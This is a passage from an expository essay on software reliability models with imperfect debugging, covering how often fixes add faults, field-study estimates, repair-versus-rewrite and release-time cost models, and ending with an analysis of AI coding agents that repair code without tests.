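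Second-year data can distinguish the linear law, which predicts 32 more failures that year, from the Goel–Okumoto curve, which predicts 17. The difference is about three standard deviations, but many teams have already released the program by then.

The levelling-off law is a partial exception. With no learning and the constants that match it to the repair-driven model, it also matches Goel and Okumoto's model, so no failure record, however long, would distinguish the three.

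### Ranking models on old records

Papers that propose a new model usually fit it and several rivals to one or two published records, then rank them. In *An SRGM Considering Mutual Fault Dependency*, for example, Haque and Ahmad (2021) propose a model in which a repair may introduce new faults or correct some future ones without further work. They compare it with eight established models on two data sets which, they note, many studies have used. Reusing a record makes results comparable, which is why Huang and colleagues chose Ohba's, but the rankings can then depend on a handful of projects from decades ago.

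AL-Saati ranked sixteen models on ten criteria, using Ohba's record and the 21-week one, and the two records gave different rankings. Zhang, Teng and Pham's model came first on Ohba's record and ninth on the 21-week record, while a plain logistic curve came fifth on Ohba's and first on the 21-week record. At least four of the ten criteria are different ways of expressing the same squared errors, and all ten measure only how well the models match the data they were fitted to.

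The fitted constants for Ohba's record are more informative than the ranks. The faults added are calculated here from the published constants.

| Model | Faults at the start | Faults added in 19 weeks | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | 739 | 0 | 2,661 |
| Yamada, exponential growth | 774 | 2.5 | 2,661 |
| Learning testers, perfect repair | 382 | 0 | 1,577 |
| Pham, Nordmann and Zhang | 290 | 138 | 2,127 |
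| Pham and Zhang | 167 | 211 | 1,581 |

In the first two rows, the extra constant reduced the squared error by less than 0.1%. AL-Saati allows for complexity by dividing the error by the number of weeks minus the number of constants. By this measure, the exponential model is worse, at 166.3 against 156.6.

The third and fourth rows can't both be best fits. Pham, Nordmann and Zhang's model becomes the learning model with perfect repair when α = 0, so its smallest possible error is at most 1,577. The published error is 2,127, so the search did not find the best fit. AL-Saati used a social spider algorithm instead of the standard methods. On this evidence, the ranking partly reflects how well the algorithm happened to do on each model. The estimate of 138 added faults is an artifact of the same search.

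In the last row, the fitted α is 40 per week, so nearly all of the 211 new faults enter the program within the first day. This is effectively the same as starting with about 379 faults, close to the 382 in the model with perfect repair.

The best-fitting model, by Zhang, Teng and Pham, had a squared error of 1,280. By the scaling argument, a model with perfect repair and the same learning curve fits equally well, so p and β can't have contributed. The better fit must come from having separate constants for how fast testers learn and how good they become.

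### Predicting failures held back from the fit

A fairer test is to fit each model to the early part of a failure record and compare its forecast with the rest. Huang and colleagues fit models at successive points during software testing and plot the relative error, which is the predicted total number of failures minus the actual total, divided by the actual total. A positive value means the model predicted too many failures.

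In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013) searched about 2,100 papers and found 19 with usable failure data, covering 32 closed-source and six open-source projects. They fitted eight models to the first two-thirds of each record and forecast the rest, counting a prediction as good if it came within 10 per cent. Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model, Goel and Okumoto's model and the learning model with perfect repair were among the best predictors for the closed-source projects. The Gompertz curve and one of Yamada's models did best on the open-source projects.

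Judged on both fit and prediction, even the best models did well on only slightly more than half of the industrial data sets. All eight models assume perfect repair, and the measure of fit does not penalize extra parameters.

*Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?* compares 22 models on sixteen failure records using the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. The infinite-failure models, which set no limit on the expected number of failures, could predict better than the finite ones, especially early in testing. The paper suggests that imperfect debugging makes a finite limit a rather strong assumption. However, the result does not show that repairs add faults, because none of the models contains a fault introduction rate, and an endless supply of ever rarer faults would favour the infinite-failure models just as much.

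Neither comparison therefore tests whether imperfect-debugging models predict better. As long as β is below p and the detection rate can scale freely, a repair-driven model is algebraically equivalent to its perfect-repair counterpart, so the two make exactly the same forecasts whatever the data. The repair-driven model's Akaike score is two points worse if β is estimated and four points worse if both β and p are.

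The question is still open for time-driven models, and settling it would take failure records much longer than the 19 to 21 weeks of the usual examples. Until then, Huang and colleagues sensibly advise running several representative models in parallel, because nobody can tell in advance which will suit a given project.

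## Measuring how often fixes add faults

Failure counts can't show whether a team's repairs often fail to remove faults or often add new ones, but the team's own records can. A bug tracker holds the failure reports and the dates programmers closed or reopened them. A version-control system stores each change to the code as a *commit*, with its author, its date and the lines it altered. With both, an engineer can estimate p and β by counting.

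Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006), in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*, sort repairs by whether the number of remaining faults goes down by one, stays the same or goes up by one. The share of repairs that lower the number minus the share that raise it is p − β, Musa's fault reduction factor. This factor doesn't show a team what to improve, because repairs that did nothing and repairs that swapped one fault for another both count as no change. A log should therefore record whether each repair removed its target and how many new faults it added.

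### A log of 1,000 fixes

Suppose the programmers who look after the library program have a log of 1,000 fixes, to this program and to similar ones. Testers had to reopen 60 of them because the same failure came back, and the team has traced 110 new faults to the fixes. Then

p = 1 − 60/1,000 = 0.94 and β = 110/1,000 = 0.11.

R is 0.11/0.94, or about 0.12. A program that starts with 100 faults will need 100/(0.94 − 0.11), or about 120 repairs. About 13 of the 20 extra repairs fix new faults, and about 7 repeat a repair that failed.

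If the team found only half of the new faults that its fixes caused, β is really 0.22. The program then needs 100/0.72, or about 139 repairs, and R is 0.23. Doubling β raises the forecast by only 15 per cent because p − β is still far from zero. If the team had estimated β at 0.44, with p still at 0.94, the same error would raise the expected total from 200 repairs to about 1,670.

Estimating p requires counting repair attempts, not reports. If 1,000 reports each ended in a successful fix, and 60 of them needed a second attempt, the team made 1,060 repairs and p is 1,000/1,060, or 0.943. Counting reports would give 0.940, a small difference that grows when programmers need several attempts. Reopened reports are also an imperfect count of failed repairs, because users sometimes file a new report when an old failure returns, and testers sometimes reopen a report when a different fault produces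 the same symptom.

### Tracing a new fault to the fix that caused it

The usual tracing method is SZZ, which Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, credit to Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005). To estimate β, an engineer adds a fourth step to the original three:

1. Search the commit messages for bug numbers, to find the commits that fix bugs.
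2. Compare the code before and after each fix, and list the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Look up which earlier commit last wrote each of those lines. SZZ treats that commit as the one that introduced the fault.
4. Check whether the earlier commit was itself a fix. If so, the fault counts towards β.

For example, in March a programmer corrects the February rule in the library's loan program. In December the program crashes on any loan that runs past the end of the year, and a colleague fixes the crash by changing one line. The version history shows that this line came from the March fix, so that fix added a fault.

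Xiao and colleagues point out that SZZ can't trace a fix that only adds lines, because there is no older line to look up. If the December crash came from a missing check, and the colleague inserted one, SZZ would miss the March fix. Xiao and colleagues also used SZZ only where a fix changed a single file, since a fix spread over several files can lead back to several earlier commits. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (2025), which uses SZZ to date bugs, describes two other weaknesses. Programmers often include unrelated edits in a fix, so SZZ can flag harmless commits, and poor bug reports can lead it to the wrong commit.

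*A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) cites earlier work showing that missing links between reports and code also bias the quality models built from such data. Missing links make β look too low, while unrelated edits make it look too high, so nobody can tell in advance which way an SZZ estimate errs. A team can correct the estimate by checking a sample by hand. Suppose it checks 50 of its 110 traced faults and finds that 40 came from the fix SZZ identified. It also checks 40 of another 400 faults that SZZ didn't trace to a fix, and finds that three came from one. The corrected count of faults added by fixes is 110 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.075, or 118.

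The Linux kernel's guidelines ask anyone who repairs a fault introduced by an earlier commit to add a line beginning "Fixes:" with that commit's identifier and title. An engineer can collect the commits that carry this tag and count how often the commits they name carry one too. A programmer who understands the fault can name its source even if the repair only adds lines. But authors sometimes leave the tag out, and they also use it when finishing an incomplete repair. A pair of tagged commits may therefore be evidence about p rather than β, and someone has to read the commit messages to find out.

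### Allowing for faults not yet found

A log closed today misses the faults that recent fixes have added and nobody has met yet. If testers find each fault at rate b, they find a fault within w weeks of its arrival with probability 1 − e^(−bw). With b = 0.05, this is 93 per cent after a year but 18 per cent after four weeks. If the team made its 1,000 fixes at a steady pace over T weeks and closed the log on the last day, the expected share of new faults already found is

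1 − (1 − e^(−bT))/(bT).

For T = 52 this share is 64 per cent, so with 110 faults in the log the estimated total is about 171, and β is about 0.17. If the team waits another 26 weeks before counting and keeps tracing faults to the same 1,000 fixes, the share rises to 90 per cent. Incomplete tracing adds to the shortfall. A team that closes the log on the last day and links 78 per cent of the new faults it has found to the fixes that caused them will have recorded only half of the new faults.

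Failed repairs also take time to show up, though usually less, because testers tend to rerun the failing case soon after a fix.

This correction needs a value for b, which can be estimated from the log. Each traced fault has a delay between the fix that added it and the failure that revealed it, and these delays reflect how fast testers find faults, whatever β is. The closing date cuts the longer delays out of the record, so a simple average would make b too high. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that AI coding agents find with the ones that maintainers fix, shows one way to handle a similar problem. It models when maintainers fixed bugs that were present in a repository on a chosen date, and assumes a constant chance of repair for each remaining bug. The model uses only how early in the record the observed fixes fall, so the unknown total number of bugs cancels out.

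*PROBE* also measures time in bug-fixing commits instead of days. In calendar time, a fall in repairs can mean either that few bugs remain or that the maintainers were busy with something else. *PROBE* warns that bugs nobody ever fixes don't appear in such data, and that it may become harder to link later fixes back to the starting date. Both problems also affect a repair log, so a corrected β is still likely to be somewhat low.

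### Why a share of bad fixes is not β

Field studies usually publish the percentage of fixes that went wrong. Suppose the library team's 110 new faults came from 70 of its 1,000 fixes: 50 fixes added one fault each, 15 added two, and 5 added six. Suppose also that 10 of these 70 were among the 60 fixes that testers reopened. The team could then report any of three bad-fix rates:

- 6 per cent, if a bad fix is one that missed its target.
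- 7 per cent, if it is one that added at least one fault.
- 12 per cent, if it is either.

β is 11 per cent, and none of these figures measures it. The 12 per cent figure is close only by coincidence, since it includes 50 fixes that added no faults and counts only once a fix that added six.

The five worst fixes also make the estimate of β less precise. Its standard error is about 0.017, compared with about 0.010 if each fix had added at most one fault, so β is probably between 0.08 and 0.14.

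Definitions differ even more when a program has several copies of the same defect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, describe a Linux fix that corrected a flaw in several file systems but missed it in another, tmpfs. They class the fix as incomplete. An engineer who treats each copy as a separate fault would say that the repair removed the faults it targeted, added none, and left one original fault in place. On that view, the repair lowers neither p nor the quality of the repairs, and the tmpfs copy belongs in the starting number of faults, a.

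### What the field studies measured

Gokhale and colleagues make the strongest claim about bad fixes. Citing Levendel, they say that programmers reintroduced most of the faults customers encounter, but they give no percentage. The Bell Labs summary of Levendel's paper, *Reliability Analysis of Large Software Development* (1990), gives no percentage either. It describes defect removal as the bottleneck in getting a system ready.

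The claim is less startling than it sounds, because it concerns the faults left after testing. At time t, a·e^(−pbt) of the original faults remain, out of a·e^(−(p−β)bt) in all. The share of remaining faults that came from repairs is therefore

1 − e^(−βbt).

With β = 0.11 and b = 0.05, the share of remaining faults that repairs added is 25 per cent after a year of testing and passes one half after about 126 weeks. A large system that began with 10,000 faults would by then have about 54 left, half of them new. Levendel's customers could have met mostly reintroduced faults even though each repair added few.

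The highest published rate is in *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (Purushothaman and Perry, 2005), which reports that nearly 40 per cent of changes to fix faults resulted in further faults. Their earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, explains the method. They studied one subsystem of the 5ESS telephone switch, which had nearly two million lines of code and 31,884 modification requests. They looked for lines that were changed more than once. If the later change was a bug fix, they assumed that the earlier one had been wrong.

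They acknowledge that the later fix might have repaired a fault older than both changes, but dismiss this objection after looking at some sample data. The denominator is also a problem, because the chart behind the 40 per cent appears to cover only lines that people changed more than once. That would leave out every fix whose lines nobody touched again.

Their other results suggest that 40 per cent is too high. Fewer than 4 per cent of one-line changes introduced an error, and the chance of at least one error reached nearly 50 per cent only for changes of more than 500 lines. About half of all changes altered fewer than ten lines, and 95 per cent altered fewer than fifty. Fixes would probably have to be much riskier than other changes of the same size to introduce errors 40 per cent of the time.

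These figures can also be used to test van Pul's assumption that new faults increase in proportion to the size of a change. At one fault per hundred lines, a 500-line change would add five faults on average and would almost never be free of them. About half of the 5ESS changes of that size had no known faults. For a one-line change, the same assumption gives a 1 per cent chance of a new fault, which is within the 4 per cent limit. Large changes therefore seem to add fewer faults per line than the assumption implies, though the study counted only errors in the changed lines, and a big change has more chances to break code elsewhere.

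In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined samples of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. They judged at least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the fixes to be incorrect, counting only mistakes that had affected users. The rate was 39 per cent for fixes to concurrency bugs, which appear when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The study reports incorrect fixes as a single class, so its percentages limit the possible values of p and β but do not determine either.

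The consultant Capers Jones gives a figure that applies more directly to β. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a practitioner's blog post, quotes him as saying that roughly 7 per cent of repairs contain a new defect, and that the rate has passed 20 per cent in very complex and badly structured applications. The quotation doesn't include his counting method or the projects he counted.

Xiao and colleagues looked for regressions that led to other regressions. They used bug reports, supplemented by the SZZ algorithm, to link 1,579 regressions in Linux (versions 2.6.12 to 4.9) to the commits that caused or fixed them. Of 1,542 fixing commits, 60 (3.9 per cent) had also introduced a regression. This underestimates the bad-fix rate because it leaves out new faults that nobody reported as regressions, and because only 1,128 of the regressions had both a known cause and a known fix. Adjusting for the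 missing links would raise the rate to about 5 per cent.

In one chain, a fix for graphics memory on Intel chips caused a crash, the fix for the crash broke an older chip, and the fix for that caused another regression. Fixing the whole chain took 290 days. A developer wrote in the bug reports that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Of the 100 chains found, five contained three regressions and the rest contained two. This 5 per cent chance of a chain continuing is close to the overall rate at which fixes cause regressions, as the branching model would predict if every repair carried the same risk. Five cases are weak support, particularly because the chains overlap, with 24 of them belonging to one group of 14 connected bugs. That group is better evidence that a few repairs account for a large share of the regressions.

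Su, Pradel and Chen (2026) give the largest recent count in *RippleGUItester*. They didn't need SZZ because Firefox's bug tracker links bugs to the changes that introduced them. Of 97,347 changes that developers merged between May 2019 and January 2025, 11,910 (12.2 per cent) introduced at least one bug. They consider this conservative because some bugs go undetected and others lack a link. The count covers new features and tidying as well as fixes, so it isn't a bad-fix rate. Their examples do include fixes, such as one that restored a missing scrollbar on the settings page but made the search box shift whenever a search found nothing.

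Security fixes go wrong too, although they receive more scrutiny than most. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that classed 12 per cent of security fixes as incomplete. In their own study, finished by August 2022, they searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for Linux fixes described as incomplete or incorrect. They confirmed 26, about 1 per cent of the kernel's more than 2,650 publicly registered security flaws. The gap between 1 and 12 per cent probably comes more from the search method than from Linux, since a keyword search finds only mistakes that somebody described using those keywords.

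Most of the 26 bad fixes went unnoticed for 50 to 200 days, but one lasted 1,564. Its programmer had initialized the same padding field twice and left the neighbouring field uninitialized, so the kernel leaked data. The causes match three on Shooman and Natarajan's list from 1977: programmers misread the symptoms, overlooked similar code elsewhere, or made a new mistake while writing the correction.

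### What the studies imply for R

To convert these shares into R, we need to know how many faults a bad fix adds and whether it also misses its target. None of the studies reports both, but we can still calculate a limit by assuming the worst case, in which every bad fix misses its target. If s is the share of bad fixes and each adds k faults, then p = 1 − s and β = sk, so R reaches 1 when k = (1 − s)/s.

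| Source | What the share counts | Share, s | Faults each bad fix must add for R to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Linux regression fixes that caused another regression | 3.9% | 25 |
| Jones, in *Incorrect bug fixes* | Repairs containing a new defect | 7% | 13 |
| Su and colleagues | Firefox changes of any kind that introduced a bug | 12.2% | 7 |
| Yin and colleagues | Incorrect fixes in operating systems | 14.8–24.4% | 6 to 3 |
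| Jones, in *Incorrect bug fixes* | The same, for badly structured applications | over 20% | 4 |
| Yin and colleagues | Incorrect fixes to concurrency bugs | 39% | 1.6 |
| Purushothaman and Perry | Fixes that led to further faults | 40% | 1.5 |

If a bad fix typically adds about one fault, R is well below 1 in every row, and repair reduces the number of faults. For ordinary maintenance, most of the studies are consistent with an R of about 0.05 to 0.3, though undiscovered faults could raise it. If Yin and colleagues caught only half of the incorrect fixes, their top figure would become 49 per cent. R could then reach 1 with about one new fault per bad fix, but only if every bad fix also failed to remove the fault it targeted, which is unlikely.

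The sample of projects is narrow. Linux, Firefox and the 5ESS switch all have experienced maintainers, code review and many users who report problems. Purushothaman and Perry attribute their low error rate for one-line changes partly to inspections. Fixes by a small team without reviewers could add faults much more often.

R is most likely to approach 1 for concurrency bugs. *The Evolution of Data Races* examined programs in which separate threads use the same variable without coordinating, and found that the number of such variables stayed high or rose over time. In Columba, an open-source email program, several revisions that developers labelled as bug fixes increased the number. But the sharpest increases came from new features, so bad repairs aren't the main cause of the growth.

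There is less evidence for old code. Jones's figure of more than 20 per cent is for badly structured applications, and code structure usually worsens with age. Purushothaman and Perry also cite work by Graves and others, who found that a module's expected number of faults is proportional to the number of past changes to it. This pattern would appear if each change added a constant number of faults, but also if modules that were faulty from the start needed more changes.

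None of these studies measures urgent fixes. The closest evidence is about unfamiliar code, which programmers are more likely to work on in an emergency. Yin and colleagues found that 27 per cent of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files involved. This is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all fixes these newcomers made. If 20 per cent of all fixes were incorrect and newcomers made 10 per cent of all fixes, then 54 per cent of their fixes were wrong. If they made 27 per cent of all fixes, their error rate was the same as everyone else's.

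A team can look for these danger zones by splitting its own log by type of fix. Suppose 100 of the library team's 1,000 fixes dealt with concurrency, and these account for 56 of the 110 new faults and 30 of the 60 reopened reports. Then β is 0.56 and p is 0.70 for concurrency fixes, so R is 0.8, compared with 0.06 for the other 900 fixes and 0.12 for the whole log. If tracing missed half of the new faults, R for concurrency is 1.6. The number of concurrency faults would then grow as the team repaired them, if the new faults are also concurrency faults. If the new faults are mostly ordinary slips, the team's other repairs will clear them.

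## Deciding whether to keep repairing, stop or rewrite

The simplest rule is to keep repairing while R, the number of faults added per fault removed, is below 1. Most field studies suggest that R is roughly 0.05 to 0.3 for human fixes, so this rule nearly always favours repair. But users are affected by failures, and one fault can cause them thousands of times as often as another, so a maintenance team can reduce the number of faults with every fix and still make the program fail more often.

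### Comparing failure rates

Let r₀ be the rate at which a known fault causes failures, per machine-year (one machine running for one year), and let r₁ be the average rate for the faults that a repair adds. The repair removes its target with probability p, which lowers the program's failure rate by p·r₀ on average. It also adds β faults, which raise the rate by β·r₁. The repair therefore helps only if

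p·r₀ > β·r₁.

Dividing both sides by p·r₁ gives R < r₀/r₁. If old and new faults cause failures equally often, this reduces to the rule that R must be below 1. If new faults cause failures ten times as often as the old one, R must be below 0.1.

Suppose an old fault causes one failure in 5,000 machine-years, each new fault causes one in 100, and every repair removes the fault it targets. Repairing the old fault then removes 0.0002 failures per machine-year and adds 0.01β, so it raises the failure rate when β exceeds 0.02. With the β of 0.11 estimated from the library team's log, the repair adds 0.0011 failures per machine-year, more than five times what it removes, even though it reduces the expected number of faults by 0.89.

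New faults can easily cause failures more often than the old faults that remain. Testing tends to find frequent faults first, so an old fault still in the program is probably a rare one, while a new fault has been through only the tests the programmers ran after the fix. Rerunning the tests that passed before the change therefore lowers β and catches the new faults with the highest failure rates.

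The criterion compares failure rates just after the repair, so it is too strict if the team can find and remove new faults quickly. Suppose the program will run on 10,000 machines for five more years, and the old fault would cause ten failures in that time if left alone. Each new fault causes 25 failures during the three months the maker takes to find it and correct it on every machine. With β = 0.11, a repair leads to an average of 0.11/0.89 new faults, counting those added by later repairs, and so to about three failures. This is fewer than ten, so the repair is worth making. The break-even β is about 0.29 instead of 0.02. The 0.02 figure applies when new faults stay in service as long as the old one would have, as in a device that nobody can update.

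### Adams's study of preventive fixes

In a study published in 1984, Adams compared two ways of using fixes for IBM's software products. In preventive service, a user installs fixes for defects that have not yet caused that user trouble. In corrective service, the user installs a fix only after having the problem. Preventive service avoids some failures, but somebody has to prepare, distribute and install the fixes, and the fixes can contain design errors of their own.

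Adams modelled failures as random events in running time, with a different rate for each defect. He found that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from removing a fairly small number of high-rate defects, which users find early in the life of the code. He judged that the typical user would do better with corrective service for most defects found after the code had hundreds of months of use.

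A hypothetical program with 1,000 faults shows why the cut-off comes so early. Twenty of the faults each cause a failure every 5 machine-years, and the other 980 each cause one every 5,000. The twenty account for about 95 per cent of all failures. After 300 machine-months of use, or three months on a hundred machines, users have met nearly all of the twenty and only about five of the rest. Fixing those 25 faults without adding new ones removes 2.5 per cent of the faults and about 95 per cent of the failures.

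Fixing the other 975 faults would prevent at most about 0.2 failures per machine-year. If β = 0.11 and each new fault causes one failure per 100 machine-years, the fixes would add about 107 faults, which would cause about 1.1 failures per machine-year until somebody found them.

A user who has already met a rare fault evidently does whatever triggers it, so r₀ on that machine is probably far above the average, and the fix is worth the risk. The maker can write the fix once and give it only to the users who need it.

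The argument for leaving rarely triggered faults in place assumes that failures happen by accident, which is a poor assumption for security. A flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 machine-years can cause a failure on the first day after an attacker learns of it, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is no reason to leave it unrepaired.

### Debugging that goes out of control

In the models with a constant β, R stays the same however many faults remain. Shooman and Natarajan assumed instead that the program's existing faults make new ones more likely, because each change can interact with them. If n faults remain, a team in their model adds g·n faults per person-month of debugging. While faults are plentiful, the team corrects a fixed number, k, per person-month, because the limit is the number of programmers. (The letters here are simpler than theirs.) Hence

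dn/dt = g·n − k,

n(t) = (n₀ − k/g)·e^(gt) + k/g,

where n₀ is the starting number and t counts person-months.

The outcome depends on whether the initial number of faults, n₀, is above or below k/g. In the example, k = 10 and g = 0.125, so the threshold is 80 faults. A program that starts with 100 faults gains 12.5 in the first person-month and loses 10, and its net gain increases after that. It has 200 faults after about 14 person-months. In the same time, the same team would reduce a program with 70 faults to 20. R in this model is g·n/k, so it is initially 1.25 for the first program and 0.875 for the second.

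When the number of faults drops below a lower threshold (20 in the example), managers move staff to other work, and the team corrects a share h of the remaining faults per person-month. Shooman and Natarajan call the model controlled if h is above g, because the number of faults then decays towards zero. If managers withdraw people too early, h can fall below g. Faults then build up again, managers bring people back, and the number of faults oscillates.

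Shooman and Natarajan say that experienced software managers confirmed that debugging goes out of control on rare occasions. The managers then either scrap the program and rewrite it or bring in a new team, which their report calls "Super Debuggers". This evidence is again testimony, and Shooman and Natarajan concede that they lacked the data to validate any of these models.

### Debugging or rewriting

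Their cost analysis starts when an unstable program has grown to n′ faults and a better team takes over. The money already spent is the same whichever option the managers choose, so it drops out. Let W be the cost of rewriting the program, including its testing, divided by the cost of one person-month of debugging. Let D be the person-months needed for the last stage, from 20 faults to an acceptable residue. With the new team's k and g, the two options cost the same when

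n′ = k/g − (k/g − 20)·e^(−g(W − D)).

Rewriting is cheaper than debugging only above this number of faults. As rewriting becomes more expensive, the boundary rises towards k/g but never passes it, because above k/g the new team would lose control as well.

In the example, a program of 10,000 machine words starts with 100 faults, and the first team lets the number rise to 350. The new team has k = 12.5 and g = 0.035, so its threshold is 357 faults. The new team needs about 137 person-months to get down to one fault. The contract price is $600,000, with a penalty of $6,000 for each month of delay.

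| | Further debugging | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Work | $410,100 | $500,000 |
| Late penalty | $83,640 | $51,600 |
| Total | $493,740 | $551,600 |

Debugging is cheaper here, though Shooman and Natarajan warn against generalizing, because the answer depends on the program's costs and penalties. The result is also more sensitive to small changes than the table shows. With the other figures unchanged, debugging would stop being the cheaper choice at about 353 faults, only three more than the program has. If the new team's g were 0.036 instead of 0.035, its threshold would be 347 and the number of faults would grow. No project could measure g that accurately in time to use it.

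The rewriting column also depends on who does the work, because in this model a rewrite makes sense only if a better team does it. The $500,000 is the original development budget, which the first team spent without producing a working program. If the same team writes the new version, that version will also start with about 100 faults, above the threshold of 80, and debugging will go out of control again.

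### Choosing a release date

A release-time model treats the end of testing as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the higher cost of failures in use. Xie and Yang (2003), in *A study of the effect of imperfect debugging on software development cost*, extended a common cost model to imperfect repair. Kapur, Gupta and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of Introduction of Fault and Imperfect Debugging on Release Time*, begin from the same kind of model, which has three terms:

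C₁·m(T) + C₃·[m(∞) − m(T)] + C·T.

Here T is the release date, C₁ is the cost of dealing with a failure during testing, C₃ is the cost after release, and C is the cost of testing per unit of time. One more week of testing costs C. It also moves about λ(T) failures from use into testing, saving C₃ − C₁ on each. Testing should therefore stop when λ(T)·(C₃ − C₁) falls to C. With faults added by repairs, the best date is

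T* = ln[ab(C₃ − C₁)/C] / ((p − β)b).

For the library program, take Kapur and colleagues' costs of $200 and $1,500 per failure, and suppose a week of testing costs $650. The library should release the program when failures fall to one every two weeks. With p = 1, reaching that rate takes 46 weeks if repairs add no faults, and 46/(1 − β) weeks otherwise.

The formula applies when programmers keep repairing every failure after release. If they freeze the program instead, each repair made during testing lowers the failure rate by (1 − β)b for the program's whole service life, H. The cost is then C₁·m(T) + C₃·H·λ(T) + C·T, and the best release date moves differently. The table compares the two policies, with H set to three years for the frozen program.

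| β | Best release week, repairs continue | Best release week, program frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 151 |
| 0.9 | 461 | 402 |
| 0.95 | 921 | 434 |
| 0.98 | 2,303 | 0 |

In the frozen program, a repair with β = 0 saves $11,700 in later failures. At β = 0.98 it saves $234, which covers the $200 repair but not the testing needed to find the fault. The best release date therefore gets later as β rises, until it drops to zero at a β of about 0.97. Testing and repair stop being worth their cost slightly before R reaches 1. When repairs continue after release, the best date only gets later as β rises, and there is no best date once β reaches p. The formula for this case compares the cost of failures before and after release and leaves out any benefit from having the program in use.

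Kapur and colleagues add a minimum reliability at release. For a system that failed 136 times in 25 hours of processor time, minimizing cost alone gives a release time of 25.6 hours, but requiring a reliability of 0.85 raises it to 38.4 hours. They also make testing more expensive as repairs improve, since a better team costs more. Their testing cost, C/(1 − (p − β)), grows without limit as repairs approach perfection.

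The second refinement makes the release date depend on p − β, which can't be determined from the failure record. Their least-squares fit gives p − β = 0.986, which makes testing cost about 71 times its base rate. But a value of 0.9, with a and b rescaled to match, produces exactly the same failure curve. At 0.9, testing costs ten times the base rate, and the cheapest release time moves from 25.6 hours to about 39.8.

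The two papers disagree about whether managers can choose p. Xie and Yang look for the best level of repair quality as part of the cost problem, while Kapur and colleagues object that p should be estimated from failure data. Xie and Yang's question is sensible, because managers can improve repairs by hiring experienced people or adding reviews. The weak point is the cost of better repairs, since Kapur and colleagues have no data on it and choose their formula for its simplicity.

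Slow repairs also delay the best release date. Gokhale and colleagues give an example in which testers have found about 23 faults but programmers have removed fewer than 18. The usual model, which assumes instant repair, gives a failure rate of 0.062, but adjusting for the unrepaired faults raises it to 0.093. On data from a telecommunications project, allowing for this backlog moved the best release date later and increased the cost.

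A team can keep testing a program after releasing it. *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time* lists several cost models that treat the release date and the date testing ends as separate decisions. Releasing early and continuing to test suits a program whose frequent faults are gone and whose users can easily install fixes.

### How the decision goes wrong

**Bundled fixes.** Software makers often ship many fixes together, so users must accept all or none. Suppose an update fixes one fault that causes a failure every 5 machine-years and 29 that each cause one every 5,000. With β = 0.11 and new faults that each cause a failure every 100 machine-years, the update lowers the failure rate by 0.173 per machine-year, whereas the first fix alone would have lowered it by 0.199. The update looks like a success even though the other 29 fixes raised the failure rate. A sign of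 this problem is a cluster of new failures just after each release, traced to fixes for faults that hardly any user had met. A team can trace failures this way only if each fix has its own entry in the version history.

A drop in testing effort can look like a drop in faults. Suppose the library program has β = 1, so it always contains 100 faults, and 40 hours of testing a week produce five failures. If the testers cut back to four hours a week, failures drop to one every two weeks. That meets the cost model's release threshold, although the program still has 100 faults. Counting failures per hour of testing avoids this mistake, because the rate stays at one every eight hours. Shooman and Natarajan, who had data from seven large programs, called it an unsubstantiated hypothesis that fewer corrections meant fewer faults. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort,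 and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) addresses the problem by including testing effort in the release model.

**Severity ignored.** The failure-rate criterion treats every failure as equally bad. If an old fault prints a wrong date on a slip and a new one deletes the reader's loan record, a repair can lower the failure rate and still harm the library. Multiplying each rate by the average cost of a failure corrects this:

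p·r₀·c₀ > β·r₁·c₁,

where c₀ and c₁ are the costs for the old and new faults. If a deleted record costs the library 50 times as much as a wrong slip, the break-even β is 50 times lower. The warning sign is a falling failure count alongside rising hours of lost service or records to restore, and a team that logs only the number of failures will miss it.

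## Applying the test to AI agents that repair code

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a project's files, change them and run commands until it submits a result. An agent can make hundreds of repairs that no person reads, so it is useful to test whether they reduce the number of faults. As with human programmers, the test compares the faults added with the faults removed. But an agent may edit code when nothing has failed, and whether it does determines if its new faults follow the repair-driven models or the time-driven ones.

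### What sets off an edit

Suppose the library connects an agent to the lending program's tests. The agent changes the code when a test fails and does nothing when every test passes. Each edit then follows a failure, as in Ohba and Chou's model, so the usual threshold applies and the number of faults falls if β is below p.

Suppose the library tells the agent to search the program for bugs, fix what it finds, and repeat until it finds none. The agent will mistake some working code for bugs, and some of its edits to that code will break it. The number of false alarms depends on the amount of correct code, which hardly changes as the agent removes faults. Each search therefore adds faults at about the same rate even when the program has none left, much as new faults arrive with calendar time in the time-driven models.

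Suppose the agent removes a share s of the remaining faults in each sweep of the program and adds δ new ones on average. If x faults remain before a sweep, an average of (1 − s)x + δ remain after it, and over many sweeps the average approaches δ/s. With s = 0.3 and δ = 1, a program with 100 faults has about six after ten sweeps and eventually 3.3 on average. For this program, R, the number of faults added per fault removed, is 1/30 in the first sweep and approaches 1. A program that starts with no faults also ends up with 3.3 on average.

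### Repair with no tests to go by

An experiment by Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, comes close to this second case. They chose 20 competitive programming problems at random, and for each, 40 C++ programs that contestants had submitted, some correct and some not. They gave a language model one program with an instruction to fix its bugs, then fed the output back in for up to 100 rounds. The model received only the current code, with no tests, record of earlier edits or description of the problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all its hidden tests, 23 on average, within the time limit.

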